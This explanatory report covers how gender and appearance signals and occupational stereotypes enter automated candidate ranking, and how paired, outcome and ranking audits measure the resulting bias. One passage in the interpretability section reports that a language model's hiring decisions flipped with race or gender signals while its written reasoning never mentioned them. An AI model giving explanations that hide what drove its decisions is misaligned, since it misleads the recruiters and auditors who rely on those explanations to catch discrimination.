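# Gender and appearance signals in automated candidate ranking: how they reproduce occupational stereotypes and what audits have found

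## Where do gender and appearance enter a candidate ranking?

Candidate ranking software scores or orders job applicants so that recruiters look first, or only, at those near the top. Employers use it because they receive more applications than their staff can read. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues put the average at more than 100 candidates per job posting, and large companies can get many times that. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that each position drew an average of 2,404 applications at 156 employers that screened people through pymetrics, a firm that assesses applicants with online games.

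A gender signal is anything in a candidate's profile from which a person or program can infer gender, such as a first name or a photograph. An appearance signal is anything that shows how the candidate looks, such as a photograph, a video, or a score computed from either. Both can move a candidate up or down a ranking for reasons unrelated to ability, and the direction may depend on whether people think of the job as a woman's or a man's.

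Estimates of how many employers use ranking software differ widely. SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff, ran a survey in December 2025 for its report *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes uses such as interview scheduling and placing job advertisements, so the share that ranks candidates must be smaller. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

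Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, polled 1,000 US hiring managers for a 2026 report. According to Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. If that 35% is a share of the AI users only, it comes to about 28% of all the managers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a far higher estimate, that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. "Algorithm" is a broader term than "AI" and may include plain keyword filters, which would explain part of the gap. The best current figure for ranking with AI is roughly three in ten, but it is uncertain because the company that ran the poll sells a related product.

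### What an application contains

Joanna Pryce, an invented candidate, applies for a mechanical engineering job at a pump manufacturer. On the online form, she selects "Ms" as her title and "female" as her gender. Her résumé has her name and "she/her" at the top, with a photograph in the corner. Further down are a degree from a women's college, two seasons as captain of a softball team, and a fourteen-month gap between jobs. If the company is interested, she will record a video interview.

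A candidate's courtesy title, gender field and pronouns identify their gender directly. A first name is almost as reliable. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used 220 first names to test language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can read a résumé and answer questions about it. Five of the names, including Jordan and Taylor, could belong to a man or a woman.

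The college, the softball and the gap are proxies, which are features that correlate with gender without stating it. A recruiter in a hurry may overlook all of them, but a program that learns from past hiring decisions can still give them weight.

A résumé photograph reveals more than a candidate's gender. Fernández-Reino and Rovira (2024), in *Do ethnic minorities have incentives to omit photographs from résumés?*, call it the most conspicuous signal of ethnicity that a résumé can include, and note that it also shows employers a candidate's religion (through a headscarf, for instance), weight and attractiveness at the first stage of hiring.

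Whether an applicant's file includes a photograph depends on the country. German applicants normally attach a professional-looking one, even though employers may not ask for it. In the Netherlands the practice has become less common but still exists. In Britain a photograph now looks unprofessional, which Fernández-Reino and Rovira trace to the country's early law against racial discrimination, passed in 1968. They used data from a 2016 to 2018 field experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real vacancies. To try to match local custom, the researchers put a photograph on 90% of the German applications and half of the Dutch ones.

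In South Korea, 67.3% of 169 companies that advertised entry-level jobs on one employment platform between February and May 2024 required a photograph, according to a survey by the civic group Bom Education reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *[WHY] The reason Korean companies ask applicants for photos*. Recruitment specialists told the newspaper that employers mostly want to check that the interviewee is the person who applied, though for flight attendants, hotel staff and sales jobs some also want to know whether the applicant's image suits the role. The custom is fading among top employers, though Hyundai Motor's careers site has a photograph field. Samsung's has none, and public institutions stopped asking for photographs after government guidelines in 2017. In the United States, federal guidance tells employers not to request them.

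Rozado lists China, Japan, South Korea and several Middle Eastern countries as places where résumés customarily include a gender field, along with some traditional formats in India and Germany. The custom has loosened in Japan. In 2021, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published *履歴書の様式例の作成について* ("On the creation of a sample résumé format"), which replaced the choice between "male" and "female" with an entry that applicants may leave blank. A group that supports LGBT people had asked for changes to the old standard form the year before. The new form is not legally binding, and companies may still use their own. The copy that Fukuoka Prefecture distributes keeps a box for a photograph, marked for use where one is necessary. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a growing number of firms, led by large corporations, use application forms with no gender section and no requirement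 for a full name or a face photograph.

A ranking tool that an employer uses in several countries will receive different files. Joanna's application in Osaka might have a photograph and a blank gender field. In Manchester it would probably have neither, but it would still include her first name and the softball team.

### From the file to the recruiter's choice

A candidate may enter a ranking before applying for anything, because recruiters search professional networks and résumé databases, and software orders the results. At this point, the signals come from the candidate's public profile, which typically includes a name, a photograph, a work history and perhaps pronouns. Visibility also depends on the candidate's contacts, and gender can affect who those contacts are. Fabris and colleagues cite research on one professional network whose software recommended women as connections less often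 than men with similar success rates.

Once she applies, a parser (software that extracts information from a document) turns the résumé into a record with separate fields for name, employers, dates, degrees and skills. The designer can remove the obvious signals by leaving out the name, title, gender field and photograph, but the dates still show the fourteen-month gap and the education field still contains the name of the college. Some employers skip the record and give the whole document to a language model, which then receives every signal in the text. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also process the photograph.

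Scoring comes next. Some programs compare the record with the job description, and others compare the candidate with people who already do the job, as pymetrics did. Its applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the firm trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, and the model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. That calculation would not use Joanna's name, photograph or résumé, but if the pump company's engineers are nearly all men, her score would measure how closely her play resembles theirs.

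A video interview reintroduces these signals. Fabris and colleagues describe programs that infer personality and "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Joanna's face and vocal pitch indicate her gender, and the recording also shows her age, clothes and looks. HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, a trade-press item, gave rough figures for companies that use AI in interviews: 59% assessed tone or body language, and 58% collected facial recognition data.

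The software then sorts applicants by score or applies a cutoff. At pymetrics the cutoff was 0.5, and on average 58.2% of a position's applicants scored above it. The rest were likely to be rejected without anyone looking at their applications. Small effects therefore matter most near the cutoff. If something in Joanna's data lowers her score from 0.51 to 0.49, it probably ends her application.

The recruiter sees a list. Some pymetrics clients saw the scores in their recruiting software as red, yellow and green labels, and others saw five tiers. The screen can show anything the employer has stored next to the label, including Joanna's name, title, pronouns and photograph, even if none of these went into the score.

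Finally, the recruiter decides whom to interview. The order of the list strongly influences that decision but does not determine it. When there are fewer applications, candidates in the bottom half of a ranking can still make the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time, according to earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite. They do not say whether recruiters chose these lower-ranked candidates because of a face or a name. The choice also becomes data, because employers use records of who got the job and who stayed to build the next version of the software.

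### Two routes: the score and the display

Joanna's gender can therefore affect the result in two ways. On the score route, the system uses the signal to compute the score. If an otherwise identical John Pryce would get 0.58 where she gets 0.49, the harm is done before a recruiter opens the list, even if nobody at the company ever knows she is a woman. On the display route, the system leaves gender out of the score but shows the signal beside it, and a person reacts to it. Joanna and John both get 0.58, but the recruiter calls John after looking at their photographs.

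Gender and appearance can influence a ranking through the scores a tool computes, the information it shows recruiters, or both. Removing names before scoring, a common precaution, removes only some of these signals from the scores, and the names can still influence recruiters if they reappear on screen. An employer might instead hide names and photographs from recruiters but score the full text of each résumé. If a mention of a softball team then lowers a woman's score, the recruiter sees only that "Candidate 17" did poorly and can't tell why.

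The two routes call for different tests. Comparing the scores of matched applications misses whatever recruiters do with the photographs, and studying only recruiters' choices may lead researchers to blame recruiters for an ordering that the software produced. The routes also differ in reach. Recruiters vary, so a candidate who meets a prejudiced one at the first company may do better at the second, but a model can give the candidate the same score at every company that uses it. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, and a rejection by such a model at one employer meant a rejection at the others that used it.

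### Occupational stereotypes and occupational segregation

Whether a candidate's gender counts for or against them depends partly on the job. An occupational stereotype is the belief that one gender suits a job, for example that nurses are women and engineers are men. Occupational segregation is the uneven spread of women and men across jobs. The two reinforce each other. Segregation enters a ranking through the employment records that software learns from, and the stereotype enters through recruiters.

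Occupations in the United States remain strongly segregated by gender. The 2025 averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* show that women were 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers and 87.3% of registered nurses, but 20.3% of software developers and 11.2% of mechanical engineers, Joanna's occupation. *Numbers Matter* (2026), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, puts their share of electricians at 3.5%. Closely related jobs can also differ sharply. Women made up 50.6% of the analysts and testers who check software, two and a half times their share of software developers.

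Fabris and colleagues describe gender stereotypes as a split between agency (leadership and the pursuit of goals), which people associate with men, and communion (warmth and care), which they associate with women. Two psychological theories explain how these stereotypes lead to worse evaluations. Madeline Heilman's "lack of fit" model (1983) holds that evaluators compare their beliefs about a person's gender with their beliefs about what the job demands, and expect failure where the two clash. Alice Eagly and Steven Karau's role congruity theory (2002) applies a similar idea to leadership, and adds that a woman who behaves as leaders are expected to may also lose favour for not behaving as people think women should.

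Lack of fit predicts that women will be penalized in occupations that men dominate, and men in occupations that women dominate. Fabris and colleagues write that most hiring experiments with matched applicants show this pattern. Joanna would expect to be at a disadvantage as a mechanical engineer and at an advantage if she retrained as a nurse. The second penalty is harder for her to escape. A résumé or video answer that emphasizes her drive and confidence brings her closer to the stereotype of an engineer, but it may also make her seem cold, which is much less likely to happen to John if he uses the same words.

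## How does a ranking system learn to match gender to occupation?

A ranking program can favour men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs even if its developers never gave it a rule about gender. It learns the pattern from its training data, which may be an employer's records of past decisions or ordinary text about people and their work. Once the program is in use, its rankings can strengthen the pattern.

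### Labels from past hires and current staff

Developers train a scoring program on examples that each come with a right answer, called the label. Nobody knows which past applicants would have done the job best, so employers substitute something they have on record, such as whether an applicant got a callback or whether a person works at the company now. During training, the program gives weight to whatever features predict the label.

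Suppose the pump manufacturer where Joanna Pryce applied trains a program on its past callbacks. If its recruiters called back 10% of the women and 10% of equally qualified men, clues to gender don't help predict who was called back, even if only one applicant in 20 was a woman. If they called back 5% of the women and 10% of equally qualified men, a clue that an applicant is a woman predicts rejection, and the program will lower her score.

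When a system learns to distinguish a company's current employees from other people, a shortage of women on staff is enough to bias it against women. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women play one of the assessment games in a certain way that has no bearing on engineering. If nine in ten of the company's engineers are men, 28% of the engineers play that way, against 20% of a comparison group with equal numbers of women and men. The program would treat the habit as a sign of a good engineer. Any method that compares employees with outsiders, as pymetrics did, runs this risk unless the developer checks for it.

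The best-known case is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh. It built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

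Amazon trained its ranking system on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015, it had realised that the system's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as the ability to write code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

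Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

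Dastin does not say how large the penalty for the word "women's" was or which label the models learned to predict. The penalty could have arisen because Amazon's recruiters favoured men, or because the models learned only to look for people who resembled earlier applicants.

### Proxies that remain when the gender field is gone

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) report in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* that Amazon's models did not use gender as an input. They argue that a biased result requires both biased hiring data and a program that can tell women's résumés from men's. Deleting the gender field does not remove that ability. If women got fewer callbacks in the past, anything that distinguishes women helps to predict callbacks, so training gives weight to details such as a women's college or a softball team.

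Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much information about gender remains in résumés. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Because women and men often have different kinds of experience, they paired men's résumés with similar women's résumés. Each pair had the same degree and field of study, closely matching skills, and no more than two years' difference in experience. They then trained programs to guess the applicant's gender from the 348,000 matched résumés.

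The table gives their results as AUROC scores, the probability that the program, given one woman's résumé and one man's, correctly tells which is which. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The first program used only word frequencies, while the second, BigBird, is a neural network that also uses context.

| Removed from the paired résumés | Program | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
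| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching to the more capable program recovered more than half of the loss from the deletions. The scores in the last two rows are probably too low, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a program trained on the shortened résumés might learn to use other clues.

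Some of the clues are easy to explain. "Eagle", "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" pointed to men, while "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", a women's college, pointed to women. So did "Grace" and "Hopper", probably because of a conference for women in computing named after Grace Hopper. Other clues are matters of style that an employer probably wouldn't think to remove, such as "overhauled" and "surpassed" for men and "organized" and "volunteered" for women.

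Language models can infer gender from details such as languages and hobbies without being trained on résumés for the task. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, then made versions with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might mention building custom PCs, and another baking pastries. They asked 18 models to identify each candidate's gender and scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 on résumés with none of these details, 0.77 with languages and activities, and 0.98 with all of them.

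Hobbies helped a lot in that experiment but made no difference in the résumés from the IT firms. This is probably because Tan and colleagues chose details that fit stereotypes, while real applicants list more varied interests and leave fainter clues spread over thousands of words. The near-perfect scores are therefore best treated as an upper limit.

A proxy for gender can come from the software an applicant uses to write a résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and asked them to write a résumé for each profile under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered job words with neutral ones. A simple program could still tell the résumés written for women's names from those written for men's, with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini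 (2024), 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) and 0.75 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 (2025).

The main clue to gender was the choice between near-synonyms. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, and Gemini tended to use *Profi*, short for "professional". The underlying profiles were identical, so the difference came from how the models responded to the name. Two people with the same career who asked a chatbot to write their résumés could therefore get different wording without either noticing. Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to recover gender from a résumé does not prove that a hiring tool uses it.

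### Associations between jobs and genders in text

A program can also learn to associate gender with occupation from text unrelated to the employer, without any record of past hiring decisions. Many programs represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which words found in similar contexts have similar numbers. If the texts mention male programmers more often than female ones, the numbers for "programmer" end up closer to those for "man". Researchers reported this pattern in 2016, along with a link between "homemaker" and "woman". Parasurama and Sedoc point out that, as a result, a tool that compares résumés with job advertisements may match men more readily to advertisements with masculine wording.

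In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained programs to predict people's occupations from their online biographies, a task close to recruiting. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations, from professors (118,400 biographies) to rappers (1,406). Each biography opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers took the occupation from that sentence and the gender from the pronouns, then trained the programs on the rest of the text. One program used only the words present, another used embeddings, and a third was a neural network that processed the words in sequence.

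"Bias in Bios" tested programs that predict people's occupations from their online biographies. For each occupation, it compared the true positive rates of women and men, meaning the share of each group in that occupation whom the program identified correctly. Among surgeons, 14.6% of whom were women, the program that used only which words appeared in a biography identified 71% of the men but 54.5% of the women. Across all 28 occupations, the programs tended to do better on women relative to men when the share of women was higher. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the program, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

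The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr". The gaps shrank and the programs stayed about as accurate overall, but the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, programs could still predict gender from the stripped biographies with up to 68.2% accuracy, against 50% for chance. The neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" when pronouns were removed, which suggests that it used the word as a proxy for gender.

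Recruiters' prejudice could not have affected these labels, because they recorded the jobs people said they had. The gap probably arises because gender is useful evidence when a biography is ambiguous. If a biography could describe either a surgeon or another kind of doctor, and most surgeons are men, "he" makes "surgeon" the better guess. The program is then more likely to misclassify a woman surgeon whose biography is otherwise identical. It can therefore keep its total errors low while making more of them about people whose gender is uncommon in their occupation. Predicting an occupation is not the same as judging a candidate, but if recruiters used such a program to search for engineers, Joanna might never appear in the results.

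### What post-training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which teaches it the associations in that text. They then post-train it on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones, partly to reduce biased treatment. Post-training changes which answers the model tends to give, but it doesn't necessarily erase the associations the base model learned. It can also overcorrect for a stereotype, or apply the correction to jobs that didn't need it.

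*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed these changes in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 (2025), whose developers published the model at each stage along with its training data. The researchers asked the model from each stage to write short stories about a worker, giving the worker's occupation and level of education but not their gender. They collected 9,600 stories across 15 occupations and used another program to identify each main character's gender.

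The odds that the character was a woman rose at every stage of post-training. They were 2.31 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on comparisons, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. Post-training clearly raised the odds, but the margins of error overlap, so it is less clear that each later stage raised them further.

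For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest, but it kept the traditional ranking of jobs from most male to most female. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 3.14 would raise an occupation from 50% women to about 76%, but one at 2% to only about 6%.

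Why this happened is unclear. The example answers contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider far too small to explain the shift. When the examples mentioned the occupations in the study, the people were mostly men. One therefore cannot predict how a language model will treat women and men just by counting how often each appears in its training text.

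*Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to choose between a woman and a man for various occupations, and examined cases where the model chose one after answering that neither was qualified. In these cases, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) strongly favoured women for politician and senator, and men for mechanic and pilot. GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured women in all the occupations with the largest gaps, including pilot and surgeon. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had introduced the new bias, but they did not have earlier versions of the models to compare. Audits of how such tendencies affect the scoring of real résumés have produced conflicting results.

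### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged these numbers over texts about women and over texts about men, and used the difference between the two averages as a "gender direction". They found a direction for race in the same way. While the model judged real IT résumés, they shifted its internal numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

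Neutralising these directions removed most of the bias. Without the change, adding realistic details about the company produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of women and Black candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. With it, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The models' internal representation of race and gender must therefore have been causing much of the difference.

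The models' written explanations did not reveal that race and gender signals affected their decisions. In one test, changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's (2025) decision on 63 résumés, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning, so a recruiter who checked the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

A model can represent gender without representing women as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for perceived competence directly in three small models from 2024, two versions of Gemma-2 and one of Llama-3. They averaged each model's internal numbers over statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. They used the position of a model's internal numbers along the resulting "expertise direction" to score how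 competent a person appeared.

To test whether this score affected hiring recommendations, they pushed the models along the direction while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. The smallest model recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without a push, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise, and 24.8% when pushed away from it. The larger Gemma model recommended fewer candidates when pushed away from expertise, but not more when pushed towards it.

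The researchers then varied the names on the résumés to signal gender and race, and found no significant difference in hiring rates. In the smallest model, the rates were 46.8% for Black women, 50.5% for Black men, 48.6% for white women and 47.7% for white men. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test could have missed a gap of a few points.

According to the paper's main text, the models' internal scores still differed between groups in the hiring task. But its appendix reports no significant gender differences and lists nearly identical scores, such as 34.94 for Black women and 35.05 for Black men in the smallest model. A separate test with career questions found gender differences in some occupations, but they varied from model to model.

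The evidence from inside models thus suggests that gender can influence a hiring decision, but not yet that models represent women as less competent at men's jobs. Both studies used IT résumés in their hiring tests, so neither shows whether the effect would reverse for nurses.

### Feedback from the tool's own choices

The candidates a tool selects affect who is in the next pool. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for engineering jobs and 20% of them are women. If the tool selects 60% of the women and 80% of the men, it selects 120 women and 640 men, so women's share falls from 20% to 15.8% (120 of 760). If those 760 people become the next pool and the tool selects at the same rates, women's share falls to 12.3%.

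The general formula is:

p′ = (p × w) ÷ (p × w + (1 − p) × m)

Here p is women's share of the qualified applicants, w is the share of qualified women the tool finds, m is the share of qualified men it finds, and p′ is women's share of those it finds. Each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by w ÷ m, which is 0.75 in this example. After ten rounds, women would make up about 1.4% of the pool. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that whenever a tool finds a smaller share of the underrepresented group than of the other group, the underrepresented group's share will shrink. In their data, women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the program correctly identified.

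The calculation counts only qualified people, although a real tool also lets some unqualified ones through. To include them, p becomes women's share of all applicants, and w and m become the overall selection rates for women and men. The calculation also assumes that w and m stay the same from round to round. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead let the gap depend on women's share when they simulated ten rounds with their neural network, following the pattern they had found across occupations. As the underrepresented gender's share fell, the gap against it grew, so the imbalance compounded.

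The strongest assumption is that each pool consists only of people the tool selected in the previous round. This is nearly true of promotion within a company, where managers usually choose senior engineers from among the junior ones, but outside hiring keeps bringing in new people. If half of each pool were new applicants, 20% of them women, women's share of the pool would level off at about 16.4%.

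Retraining the tool on records of past hires adds another feedback loop, because the employer has no records of how the people it rejected would have performed. If a score of 0.49 kept Joanna out, the company will never learn that she would have been a good engineer, and the next version's training data will have no example that could help correct the mistake.

The formula also applies when a tool favours women. If a tool found 80% of the qualified women and 60% of the qualified men, women's share of engineers would rise from 20% to 25%. The same tool would raise women's share of nurses from 87.3% to 90.2%. A tool that favours women in every occupation would therefore reduce segregation in engineering and increase it in nursing.

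## How do auditors test a ranking for gender bias?

A single score doesn't show whether a tool responded to a candidate's gender or to a weakness in her experience, so auditors compare many applications. In a paired audit, they submit the same application twice, changing only the gender signal. In an outcome audit, they compare how often the tool selects real female and male applicants. In a ranking audit, they compare where women and men appear in the list and how much attention recruiters give those positions.

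### Paired audits

The paired audit comes from experiments on human employers. Early studies sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by using résumés instead of people. The study answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, which were randomly assigned distinctively white or Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The study was a much weaker test of gender bias because, to get more callbacks, it used women's names almost exclusively for clerical and administrative jobs, so it could compare women with men only in sales.

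Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and gave half of them women's names. On average, companies contacted women and men equally often, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

Auditors can test software more strictly than employers. An employer would probably notice two identical résumés under different names, so these researchers sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A language model that processes each request separately can't compare the two copies, so the auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

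Pairs in which both versions pass or both fail reveal no gap. The evidence is in the discordant pairs, where the tool treats the two versions differently. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man passes, c the number in which only the woman does, and n the total number of pairs. The gap in favour of men is (b − c) ÷ n. McNemar's test checks whether it could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

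If the tool had no lean either way, a value above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 48,048 pairs per model, asking each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points, which is far larger than chance would explain (χ² ≈ 330). For Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) the counts were 1,873 and 1,886, so the gap was practically zero. But the model still gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,759 pairs, or about one in 13. It might have been reacting to particular names, or favouring men in some jobs and women in others, but the totals can't show which.

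### Outcome audits

An outcome audit uses real applicants and needs only two figures for each group:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

US guidelines treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call it the four-fifths rule. A small sample can produce a low ratio by luck, so auditors add a two-sample z-test. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants:

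p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Each condition excludes some cases that meet the other. A tool that selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men has a ratio of 0.6, but z is only 0.9, so the difference may well be due to chance. A tool that selects 4,800 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men has a z of 2.8 but a ratio of 0.96, so the difference is almost certainly real but small.

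The result also depends on the score an applicant needs to be selected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected women more often than men, although the sample was too small for a precise estimate. When a 4 also counted, the rates were nearly equal.

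Even a large and certain gap doesn't prove bias, because the women who applied may have been better or worse teachers than the men. An outcome audit also requires knowing each applicant's gender. In the pymetrics data, gender was missing for 52% of applicants. Gaebler and colleagues had to code gender by hand from interview videos.

### The average gap and the occupation-linked gap

Suppose a tool screens 100 women and 100 men for a nursing job and the same numbers for an engineering job. It selects 60 women and 30 men for nursing, and 30 women and 60 men for engineering. In each job the impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. The pooled selection rate is 0.45, which gives a standard error of 0.0704 and a z-score of 0.30 ÷ 0.0704, or about 4.3. Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule because the ratio is below 0.8, and both fail the significance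 test because the z-score is above the usual cutoff of 1.96.

An auditor who pools the two jobs finds that the tool selected 90 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men. The impact ratio is 1.0 and z is 0, although the tool followed the occupational stereotype in both jobs.

Auditors therefore need two measures. The average gap is the difference between women's and men's selection rates across all jobs. The occupation-linked gap is how much the difference between women's and men's rates changes with the gender make-up of the occupation. With only two jobs, it is the gap in nursing minus the gap in engineering. The table compares the tool above (A) with two others, each with 100 women and 100 men applying for each job.

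| Tool | Nursing: women / men selected | Engineering: women / men selected | Average gap (women minus men) | Occupation-linked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% / 30% | 30% / 60% | 0 points | 60 points |
| B | 50% / 40% | 50% / 40% | 10 points | 0 points |
| C | 60% / 30% | 45% / 45% | 15 points | 30 points |

Tool A has only an occupation-linked gap, and tool B has only an average gap. Tool C has both, but an auditor who looked for a penalty against women would find none in either job.

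An auditor who tests many jobs can plot each job's gap against women's share of the occupation and fit a straight line. The slope shows how much the gap changes as women's share rises. Rozado instead reports a correlation of 0.48, across 70 occupations, between women's share of the occupation and how often models chose the woman. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so it can be strong even when the gap is too small to matter.

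Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of all nursing applicants and 30% of all engineering applicants, regardless of gender. If 180 women and 20 men apply for nursing, and 20 women and 180 men apply for engineering, the tool selects 57% of the women and 33% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.58. The pooled gap is therefore only informative if women and men apply for the same jobs in the same proportions. A paired audit guarantees this because it includes a male and a female version of every application. In an outcome audit, the auditor has to calculate the gap for each job first.

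### Ranking audits

Selection rates don't reflect the order of the list. Suppose a tool recommends ten of twenty applicants, five women and five men, and puts the men in places 1 to 5. The impact ratio is 1.0, but a recruiter who starts at the top sees five men first. To measure this effect, an auditor weights each place by the attention it gets and adds up the weights for each group. If attention is proportional to 1 ÷ place, the men's weights total 2.28 and the women's 0.65, so the women get 22% of the attention. If the recruiter reads all ten applications with equal care, the women get half. The result depends heavily on the weights, which are guesses unless the auditor has observed how recruiters use the list.

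A ranking audit can also compare versions of the same résumé. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, with three versions of each: one marked "Gender: Female", one marked "Gender: Male", and one unmarked. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score, giving ties the same rank. Seven models ranked the female versions significantly higher in at least one industry. The same statistical test found no significant gap in the raw scores for any model.

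Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores varied too much for the test to detect a difference. Ranks also don't show the size of a gap. A model that always scores the woman's version a tenth of a point higher produces the same ranks as one that always scores it three points higher. Whether a tenth of a point matters depends on how close the scores in the real list are. If 200 applicants have almost the same score, it could move Joanna dozens of places.

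### Design choices that change the result

Models can look biased when they choose between two candidates and nearly neutral when they score the same candidates one at a time. Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated each résumé separately from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible and not statistically significant for any single model. A forced choice allows no ties, so a slight preference can decide between closely matched résumés like these. An auditor should test the tool the way the employer uses it. Separate scores better represent a first screening of thousands of applicants, while paired choices better represent a recruiter asking a chatbot to pick between two finalists.

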